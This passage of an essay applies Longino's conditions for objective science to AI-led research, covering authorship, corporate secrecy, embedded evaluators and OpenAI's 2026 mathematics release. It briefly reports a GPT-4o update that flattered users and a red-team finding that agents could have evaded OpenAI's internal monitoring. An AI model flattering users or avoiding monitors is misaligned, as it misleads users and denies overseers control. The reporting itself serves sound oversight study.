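One large study of this question, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 of them (0.75 per cent) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

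Another model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Hao and colleagues then measured how widely the points in samples of papers were spread. The typical spread of AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller than that of other papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. The main reason seems to be that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, and there are often few data on questions such as how some natural phenomenon began.

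Individual scientists have good reasons to join the cluster. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, though they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

The figure of 4.63 per cent compares AI papers with other papers, and doesn't show that any field now covers fewer topics. If AI papers were added to the work scientists would have done anyway, the total range of topics needn't have shrunk. AI papers also share a technical vocabulary, which may place them closer together than their subjects alone would. Most of them used older methods than today's agents, so Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary.

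Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call this "lonely crowds", in which many people build on one popular work without engaging with each other. This result bears more directly on criticism because, although a citation isn't necessarily critical, it is hard to criticise a paper without citing it.

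However, an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it. The narrowing therefore doesn't come from AI papers leading to less varied later work.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used a language model to identify which of 227 million works used AI as a research method rather than merely mentioning it. AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. It cited more computer science but not more work from other outside fields, and journals retracted it more often in most fields. Countries in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria used AI in an unusually large share of their research. This could bring new critics into international debates or draw more people to the same data-rich questions.

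Hao and colleagues found that AI research teams had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99, compared with 2.89 on other teams. If AI is replacing some of them, a field may train fewer people who could later question its methods. Messeri and Crockett warn that a field may not notice such a change. They describe scientists who believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones AI tools can test.

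### Choosing which dissent to cultivate

Longino asks communities to cultivate dissenting views. This takes years of training and funding when the dissenters are people, but anyone can set up an AI agent in an afternoon to defend almost any position. A duty to cultivate every possible view would be impossible to fulfil and would include views that nobody should want to cultivate.

Philosophers call this last difficulty the problem of pernicious diversity, and their usual example is the racist scientist. The most common reply is that racist scientists have failed to answer their critics. AI weakens this reply, because someone could train a model to defend a racial hierarchy and respond at length to every criticism. Most of the responses might be bad, but showing this would take other people a lot of time.

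Rolin replies that tempered equality requires people to hear one another respectfully, so it doesn't protect speech that undermines that requirement, however diligently the racist answers criticism. Hicks notes that this reply depends on a particular reading of Longino. If Longino wants only equal formal standing, racists may enter like everyone else and be judged on the merits of their work. If she wants a community without social hierarchy, racist views conflict with the condition itself. Hicks thinks Longino's text allows both readings, and chooses the second on moral grounds.

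Rolin's reply works well when a model generates claims that some people don't deserve a hearing, but less well when it generates polite invitations for everybody to discuss whether certain races are less intelligent. Hicks's proposal covers this second case. Funders, conferences and journals would demand stronger arguments for supporting a line of research the more harm it could foreseeably do. They could raise the burden of proof by degrees, without banning the research.

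The main objection to this is that it restricts freedom of inquiry. Hicks answers with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict freedom to prevent harm to others, and argues that such research has helped people justify racist violence. The objection is weaker for AI, because switching off an agent doesn't silence a person, although it may frustrate the person who set it up. The greater risk is that a community will call an unwelcome view harmful to avoid answering it. A judge should ask what harm the community expects and whether anyone could challenge that expectation.

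Ruling out odious views still leaves far too many to consider. Rolin distinguishes cognitive diversity, such as different methods, perspectives or evidence, from social diversity, which concerns people's values and positions in society. AI models can supply some cognitive diversity. A field limited to five AI reviewers should choose ones that miss different planted errors, even if some are less accurate overall. It could also give one of them evidence that the others lack, such as records of failed experiments.

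Models are a poor substitute for the second kind. A model prompted to write as a liver patient can repeat what patients have published, but it can't report a side effect that no patient has yet described. Patients have that evidence, so the community has to hear from them.

Rolin adds that diversity is useful only up to a point, because critics need enough shared standards for others to recognise their objections and judge the replies. A model that applied very strange standards of evidence might never make the same mistake as the rest of the community and still be useless as a critic.

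### Authorship as a form of standing

Scientists earn much of their authority from work published under their names, so who may be an author is partly a question of tempered equality. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and signed by more than 4,400 people, reserves both credit and responsibility for humans. It holds authors who use AI solely responsible for the correctness of the argument and for citing earlier work.

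OpenAI signs its mathematics as a company, and its paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as author. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the whole company achieved the result, so singling out the people who worked on the last stage would be wrong. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a later statement in which OpenAI says that claiming human authorship for an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it arose. The company accepts responsibility for the proofs' correctness. A co-author of the Leiden Declaration called it clever and "extremely political" to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

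Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The copies were useful for dividing up the search and running thousands of numerical checks, but their agreement that the argument was right would have added little.

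Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI research agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they contributed and answer questions from other scientists and the public. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on a survey with more than 600 replies, explains that authors in mathematics have traditionally understood and verified their arguments, then answered colleagues' questions about them at talks.

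The zeta result is a hard case for the Leiden Declaration. If Sumner signed the paper, he would get credit for ideas he didn't have and couldn't defend at a seminar. If a mathematician at Anthropic signed it, critics would have someone to question, but the credit would still be misplaced. A reader of Silicon Reckoner suggests listing the AI as a co-author while the human authors take responsibility for everything. This describes the work more accurately, but it would mislead readers who assume that every listed author can answer for the paper.

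Separating the two purposes of an author list would be clearer. Readers need to know which system produced an argument so that they can use its record to judge how much weight to give its next one. "Claude" is too vague for this. An unreleased research version found the zeta bound, so the success is little evidence about the version a subscriber uses. Readers also need to know who will respond if they find a mistake. A paper could give the exact model version in a statement of how the work was done, and separately name a person who has agreed to answer objections.

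Tempered equality requires a hearing for relevant perspectives, so denying a machine authorship doesn't by itself violate the condition. But a rule about authors can keep a good argument out of a venue. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many of the leading journals in computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work, and it doesn't allow collective authors. A proof that a model produced with almost no human help may therefore have no eligible author, and the association's journals would have to reject it even if it were correct and someone at the company behind the model were willing to answer every objection.

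## What private ownership does to all four conditions

Scientists can change the rule that keeps an AI-written proof out of a computing journal, because they made it, but they can't decide what an AI company publishes, who may use its models or what it fixes in the next one. Longino's fourth condition is that political or economic power must not produce a consensus, but an owner's power can also interfere with the other three, which cover venues, uptake and standards. Philosophers were asking whether her account could cope with commercial research, with a painkiller as one of their main cases, long before AI companies did much science.

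### The objection from commercial science

In 2000 a medical journal published a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. Merck preferred the second explanation and sold Vioxx until 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial found that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A year later, a memo disclosed in a lawsuit revealed to the journal's editors that the 2000 paper had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The editors published an expression of concern. The authors from outside Merck replied but did not correct the paper.

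The philosopher Justin Biddle used this case in 2007 to argue that neither Longino's account nor Kitcher's can deal with privatised research. He criticised Kitcher's ideal for assuming that the public already takes part in the right way, and thought Longino's had similar difficulties. Both describe a community that works well, and Biddle wanted to know how to organise one when a company has a lot of money at stake. He looked to adversarial systems, in which some scientists have the job of arguing against a claim.

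Manuela Fernández Pinto made a related complaint in a 2014 paper on globalised privatisation. She objected, according to *On the Conditions for Objectivity* (Jukola, 2015), that Longino's theory "does not take into account recent changes in the organization of scientific research". In *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* (Fernández Pinto, 2018), she evaluated two of the four norms as a guide for current research and found that they had important limitations.

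A sympathetic critic is more specific about where the gaps are. Borgerson (2009), in *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, argues that medical research can appear to meet all four norms while social interests seriously compromise it. She rewrites three of them:

- Venues must require people to disclose all relevant information, including competing interests. Anyone who wants the community to recognise an idea as knowledge must submit it to criticism.
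- Shared standards determine who belongs to the community, but outsiders may join a debate if they share at least one standard.
- In place of tempered equality, communities must cultivate diverse perspectives, including strong dissent.

She leaves the uptake condition unchanged. The change to the venues condition matters most for companies, because Longino's original wording requires a place for criticism but doesn't clearly oblige anyone to bring their work there.

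The best reply to Biddle and Fernández Pinto is that a norm can be useful even when people violate it. Longino's conditions identify fairly well what went wrong with Vioxx. The missing heart attacks never reached the venue where critics could have discussed them, and the authors' response to the editors corrected nothing. Her theory still gives the right reasons for condemning the research even though Merck ignored it, just as a law against fraud still defines fraud when somebody commits it.

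This reply successfully defends the conditions but leaves a practical problem. The editors could say which norm the paper had violated only after a court forced the release of the evidence. Anyone judging an AI company's science therefore needs to ask who could discover a violation and who could make the company act on it.

Some commercial influence doesn't appear as a violation in any particular paper. Jukola discusses the argument that psychiatry has neglected diet and other environmental causes of mental illness because sponsors rarely pay for work that can't lead to a patent. Even if every published study were honest and every critic got a hearing, researchers would still lack the money to develop the environmental explanation. Longino's demand that communities cultivate dissent covers this case in principle. Jukola concludes that any assessment of objectivity has to include the people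 who allocate the money, many of whom aren't scientists.

### Withholding results

An AI company decides which of its findings to share. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting of papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked one that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked hostile. This is one unnamed person's account, but outsiders would not normally learn of such decisions at all.

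Withholding a failure does more damage than withholding a success, which only leaves other scientists with one claim fewer. A missing failure changes what the published successes are evidence for. Suppose the company behind the liver classifier tests it on equal numbers of slides from ten hospitals. The classifier is right 95 per cent of the time at four of them and 80 per cent at the other six, and the company publishes only the first four results. Every published figure is true, but the overall accuracy is 86 per cent. The pathologist in the earlier example was right 88 per cent of the time, so a professor who sided with the classifier because of its better published record would be relying on the less accurate of the two.

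Secrecy of this kind is common in commercial research. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) cites findings that university researchers with industry funding were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data, methods or materials, and to delay publication. Other studies it reviews found that working with industry led researchers to publish more, and that moderate involvement improved their reputations. Research-policy scholars, who mostly count publications, therefore tend to approve of these partnerships, while philosophers who study particular cases tend to find them damaging. So even if an AI company publishes many papers, we still know little about what it has withheld.

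### Denying access to the system

The pathologist can demonstrate the classifier's fault only if she can run slides through it, and the owner can stop her at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, its programming model. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and that nobody could reproduce the papers' results without it. After researchers protested, OpenAI said they could apply for continued access.

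A newer and better model would not have solved the problem, because a critic who suspects that a 2022 result depended on a quirk of Codex has to test Codex itself. The published papers remained available, so there was still a venue for criticism, but without access to Codex critics could have offered only suspicions.

From the start, Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including drugs. *Nature* published the paper describing it in May 2024 with only an outline of the algorithm, not the code. Researchers could use a website, but it limited them to a small number of predictions a day and did not let them enter new drug molecules, which many of them most wanted to test. Meanwhile, DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the system to look for drugs.

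More than a thousand scientists signed a letter to *Nature* protesting that others could not properly evaluate the work or build on it without the code. The journal's editors defended their decision in an editorial, saying that their rule on sharing code allows exceptions and that journals should engage with private research, much of which is never published. This is a serious argument, since a journal that always insisted on code might get no paper to criticise. But such exceptions also let a company use its option of not publishing to bargain for weaker standards than a university group would have to meet.

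DeepMind promised within days to release the model for academic use, and did so in November 2024. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial purposes, and academics could request the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, which the code needs to make predictions. This is uptake by an owner, because the company changed what it did in response to a reason critics gave, and the change let critics examine the original claims.

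DeepMind's concession on AlphaFold 3 is a less impressive example because Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had already requested the code during peer review and not received it. DeepMind conceded only after a thousand people gave the same reason publicly, which suggests that it was responding at least partly to pressure. It also kept the right to decide who got the weights, and its terms barred people from using the predictions to train similar models. By then several other groups, including the Chinese company Baidu, had built their own versions from the published description. Scientists could use these to test the approach, though a fault in one of them might not be present in AlphaFold 3.

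### Deciding what the next model changes

When critics show that a university scientist's method is faulty, other groups can adopt the correction even if the scientist refuses. Only the owner can correct a closed model, and the owner's decision affects everyone who uses it.

OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In a review published in May, it explained that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated evaluations and the trials with a sample of users had both looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. It therefore had to choose between the testers'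 impressions and the test results, and it decided to launch the update.

The testers were right, but OpenAI didn't act on their criticism because its standard for a good update gave such criticism no weight. Users' complaints then changed the model within days. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and be prepared to block a launch over such problems even when the metrics looked good. This was real uptake, and it changed a standard as well as a model. But the complaints concerned a fault that millions of people could see and that made the product worse. A fault that makes a model slightly too confident about liver slides would annoy very few customers, so the pathologist can't count on the same response.

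Publishing the review also mattered, because otherwise outsiders could not have known that testers had raised the problem, and the case would have looked like a mistake no one had foreseen.

### Computing power that critics lack

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. A university group could still criticise a company's model, but it could rarely train a comparable one to test whether different data or methods would have changed the result.

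Checking a result can also take more computing power than a critic has. Kevin Buzzard could examine Anthropic's enormous Lean proof only after the company lent him a suitable machine. A proof is easier to check than a success rate because a critic has to check it only once. To check OpenAI's success rate on its 4,000 mathematics problems, a critic would have to pose a large sample of them again, probably several times each, and would need the unreleased model as well as the computers. Without them, a critic can point out that the figure might be misleading but can't produce a better one.

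Tempered equality doesn't require everyone to have the same equipment. Particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, have instruments that no outsider could afford, and physics is still considered open to criticism. But CERN's two largest experiments have separate detectors and teams that check each other's discoveries, and governments pay for both. The nearest equivalent in AI is a rival company, which has the computers and may have a motive to find fault, but also has its own product to sell.

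Money can buy influence over standards as well. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a record score on it the next month, and Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under an unwritten agreement not to train on them, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about its involvement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. None of this shows that the score was wrong, but rival companies lacked the same access, and readers couldn't question an arrangement they didn't know about. Under Borgerson's requirement to disclose competing interests, readers would have known about the arrangement, but rivals would still have lacked the same access.

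### When secrecy has a good reason

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing. The statement names no algorithms and gives no methods, and it describes the weaknesses as posing no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now intend to switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

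The case for secrecy here is much stronger than it was for AlphaFold 3. Replacing the weak algorithms across the internet takes years, and in that time criminals or hostile governments could use a published method to read other people's messages. Security researchers often delay publishing a flaw until the people responsible for the system have had time to fix it, and few people think this makes their field unscientific.

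On Longino's definition, though, the result is not yet acceptable to the community of cryptographers, because the data aren't evident to them. It may be acceptable to a much smaller community. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. This is much stronger evidence than the companies' word. But most cryptographers can only defer to the agency and can't examine the claim that there is no immediate threat. Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news, so people were already acting on a result whose reach they couldn't assess.

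Secrecy can leave reasonable criticism unanswered for years. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted. Its designers had discovered a powerful attack on such ciphers and strengthened the new one against it, but they kept the attack secret after talking to the National Security Agency. Outside cryptographers saw unexplained design choices and suspected that the agency had planted a hidden weakness. Nobody could answer them without revealing the attack. The public learned that those choices had made the cipher stronger only after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack around 1990, well over a decade later. The secrecy may have protected other systems in the meantime.

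A judge can accept this kind of secrecy and still ask for limits. The owner should say what harm publication would do and withhold only what would cause that harm. Competent people who don't work for the owner, including any who doubt the result, should see all of it. The secrecy should end when the reason for it does, in this case once the vulnerable systems have switched. Without these limits, an owner could cite "security" to withhold almost anything, since nearly every capable model has some dangerous use.

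### Open weights as a partial remedy

Some AI tools for evaluating research run on closed models that critics can't change, so Lee sees an opportunity in models whose developers release the weights. Scientists could build their own tools on these models and evaluate them with much more control.

Open weights help most with denied access. Once researchers have a copy, nobody can take it away on three days' notice, and a critic ten years later can run the exact version that produced a result. Open weights also let people other than the owner correct a model. If the liver classifier had open weights, the pathologist and a programmer could retrain it on harmless tissue and publish the repaired version for others to compare. Because outsiders can retrain open models, much of what researchers know about how training affects uptake comes from them, including the experiments on sycophancy described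 earlier.

Critics can't learn from the weights what a company found and chose not to publish, though, and the weights usually come without the training data. Retraining or even running a very large model also takes computers that many critics lack. And the best closed models are some months ahead of the best open ones, so a fault that critics find in an open model may be absent from the closed model that a field uses, and the closed model may have faults that the open one lacks. The cryptography case is harder still, because if a model can find weaknesses in the internet's encryption, releasing its weights would irreversibly give everyone that ability. Open weights therefore suit a protein model or a tissue classifier much better than they suit the most capable general systems.

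### Evaluators inside the companies

The main alternative to opening a system is to give some critics access to it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

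OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders with deep access can bring about uptake. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes several ways in which an agent could have avoided the monitoring. It also reports that when the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as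 GPT-6 Astra. Nobody without access could have found that gap, and because METR published the finding, readers can compare the criticism with the response.

Some powers to redact and delay are more worrying than others. Redacting a password or a customer's name doesn't harm criticism, and readers can judge other redactions more easily if the report marks each cut and gives the general reason. Redacting the size of an effect could make the finding useless. Delay matters most when a company is about to release a model, since a report that arrives two months later can't influence the launch decision. A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but evaluators who hope to be invited back may find a request hard to refuse.

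The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. Examiners have legal authority to enter a bank and inspect its books, and the bank can't end the relationship because it dislikes their findings. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The evaluators' independence would be more secure if the law gave them a right of access, or if a company had to explain publicly why it ended an agreement.

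These organisations mostly look for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and aren't there to check a company's claims about proteins, proofs or liver tissue. A company could have excellent safety evaluators and still publish results from only its four best hospitals. To find the results from the other six, someone who understands liver pathology would need similar access to the test results and the right to publish what the company left out.

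## Two worked assessments: AI mathematics and AI biology

Most people who judge AI-led science have only the public record, while evaluators inside a company can also find results that it left out. The public record is enough to assess two very different cases fairly. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts in autumn 2026, and a program can check many of the proofs. An AI system called Robin proposed a drug for an eye disease, and people had to test the drug on living cells because no program could.

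Both assessments are as of 5 December 2026. In each, the community is the human specialists in the relevant fields, and AI systems count as their instruments. Each condition gets one of four grades. It is met if someone with a sound objection can count on it, and mostly met if they can with known exceptions. It is partly met if the critic needs luck or the owner's goodwill, and not met if the critic has no realistic chance.

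### What OpenAI released

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9 per cent) that it had given to an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. By their percentages, OpenAI also solved special cases of about 100 problems that it didn't count as fully solved.

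One 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in any vertical strip of fixed width between real parts 0 and 1. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens admits he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

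The Xena Project estimates that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 for people to check by reading. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's own figure of 300 formalised main results in 719 manuscripts, which leaves 419. The number is also larger if it includes manuscripts whose code proves only a lesser result.

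### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The three withdrawals do not establish that only 0.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts were wrong.

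But the three withdrawals reflect only errors that somebody noticed within a day, when few people can have read much of the release. If a fatal error had a one in ten chance of being noticed that quickly, three withdrawals would suggest about 30 fatally flawed manuscripts. If the chance was one in twenty, they would suggest about 60. We can't tell which estimate is right from the withdrawals alone, because their number depends on how hard people looked as well as on how good the manuscripts were.

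The manuscripts without Lean code also need their own error rate, because all three withdrawn manuscripts came from that group. Where the code does prove a manuscript's main theorem, a mistake in the written argument can't make that theorem false. Three out of the 400 manuscripts without code is already almost twice as high a rate as three out of all 722.

One mistake caused all three withdrawals, so the release contains fewer independent results than manuscripts. The rational-number version of Hilbert's tenth problem is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's 62-page answer relies on two other results from the same release that no one had confirmed. If those two results and the new argument each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86 per cent.

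Fourteen more manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Whether to count those repairs as errors depends on how the error rate will be used. A repaired gap doesn't matter to someone who wants to cite the theorem, but it is relevant to deciding how carefully to read the next release.

To estimate the error rate, somebody would have to pay specialists to read a random sample of the manuscripts without code in full. If they read 60 and found no fatal errors, the true rate would probably be below 5 per cent. If they found three, it would probably be between 1 and 14 per cent. Specialists should also check the manuscripts that many others rely on, but report those results separately, since those manuscripts aren't a random sample.

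### Where critics of the mathematics can object

OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a site for hosting code, with rules for revising and citing them. A week earlier, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* had recommended a repository that no AI lab controls. The repository would give each paper a permanent identifier, record every change and preferably let readers comment. OpenAI says it is still exploring alternatives that the mathematical community would host.

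Much of the discussion is on blogs and social media. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that the Lean code for a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture connecting topology and category theory, probably doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem either. Both comments would help anyone about to use the manuscripts, but someone who downloads the files from GitHub could easily miss the comments.

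There is also far too much to read. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript without code, the work would take 800 weeks in total, or more than 15 years of one person's time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results. Under the recommendations, labs would provide the money but existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets it. Otherwise a company could fund talks about its successes and leave the doubtful manuscripts unread.

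The venues condition is partly met. A critic can always publish an objection somewhere, but whether other readers see it depends largely on luck. The condition would be mostly met if there were a neutral repository with comments attached to each manuscript and independent funding for checking. It would be less well met if another release of the same size came out before anyone had read this one.

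### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

OpenAI's handling of mathematical errors is the best evidence of uptake. The company withdrew the three manuscripts within a day, far sooner than many human authors do, and it explained the mistake and listed the changes in a public history file.

Criticism of OpenAI's scholarship has had less effect. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints about earlier proofs by the company's models. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. In September the recommendations asked labs to search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model had found it independently. OpenAI promised better citations in future releases, but in November the outside committee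 that reviewed its work on Yang–Mills theory found that the company hadn't properly credited the earlier research it built on.

The recommendations also asked labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. OpenAI continued, saying it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for the field. A defence can count as uptake, but this one is weak because it includes no reason why the company couldn't release the model first and test it on open problems afterwards.

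The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) is much harsher. It accuses OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also complains that mathematicians did not ask for this work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares that complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who wanted his strange identities. He adds that the association speaks only for its members, though he too wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

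Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem, but the association makes a better point when it calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". A company that publishes 722 manuscripts in a day either decides how hundreds of other people must spend their time or accepts that nobody will check much of its work.

OpenAI mostly meets the uptake condition for mathematical errors, but only partly meets it for credit and for the way it does research. The assessment of credit and research practice would improve if its next large release credited earlier work properly. The company would do worse on mathematical errors if outsiders reported serious gaps in less famous manuscripts and it left them uncorrected for months.

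### When other people prove the same result

A community can also take up a result by proving it again. The clearest example from this autumn is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given *n* variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Much faster methods exist, but according to the hypothesis, the number of steps must always be at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*.

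On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, based on an algorithm one of its models had found.

The simpler proofs added little certainty, since Lean had already checked the original, but they show that people understood the idea well enough to remove the parts it didn't need. Students and critics can now learn the result from a text that doesn't come from OpenAI and question the people who wrote it.

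Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Because mathematicians had stated the assumption openly, researchers can work out which theorems are affected. This would be much harder with an unwritten assumption like the one about hormones.

The result on the zeta function has similar support. Its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, and Leech and colleagues link to an outside replication of the check. November's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis also implies this weaker result. Readers now have good reason to believe it without relying on the 199-page manuscript. However, the manuscript makes the same claim about a larger family of functions, which the Riemann hypothesis alone doesn't cover.

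Few other manuscripts will get this treatment. Thousands of people care about 3-SAT or the Riemann hypothesis, but a technical result in a small field may have a dozen possible readers, most of them busy with other parts of the release.

### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

The public standards of mathematics faced their hardest test this autumn, when a committee of five outside experts examined a proof from OpenAI. The company had announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The physicist David Gross chaired the committee, and Arthur Jaffe, a member, had helped write the institute's official description of the problem.

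Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after the submission passed them.

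Lean would also have accepted the weaker theorem. Five people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory had to notice the difference, turn it into tests that a computer could apply, and hold OpenAI to them. This comes very close to meeting Longino's requirement for public standards, because the critics could state what was missing in terms that the author also had to accept. The committee separately applied the standard of proper credit, which OpenAI did not meet.

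The October manuscripts have no such committee. In mid-November the Xena Project wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the checks that AI-written Lean code needs, such as comparing the formal statements with the theorems in the text. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the postdoctoral mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman does believe such results, but doesn't count them as known until they have held up under personal study.

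Most people who cite a Lean proof are trusting someone else, but a sceptic can rerun the check and get an answer that, unlike an eminent professor's, doesn't depend on anybody's reputation. Outsiders can also extend the checking to manuscripts that lack code. Taylor's published instructions for verifying one's own papers should help with other people's too.

Mathematics mostly meets this condition, and does better on it than on any other. It would fully meet the condition if a named specialist confirmed, for each manuscript with code, that the formal statement matches the main theorem. The assessment would be lower if companies began to write, translate and certify their theorems without anyone outside checking the translation.

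### Whose objections count

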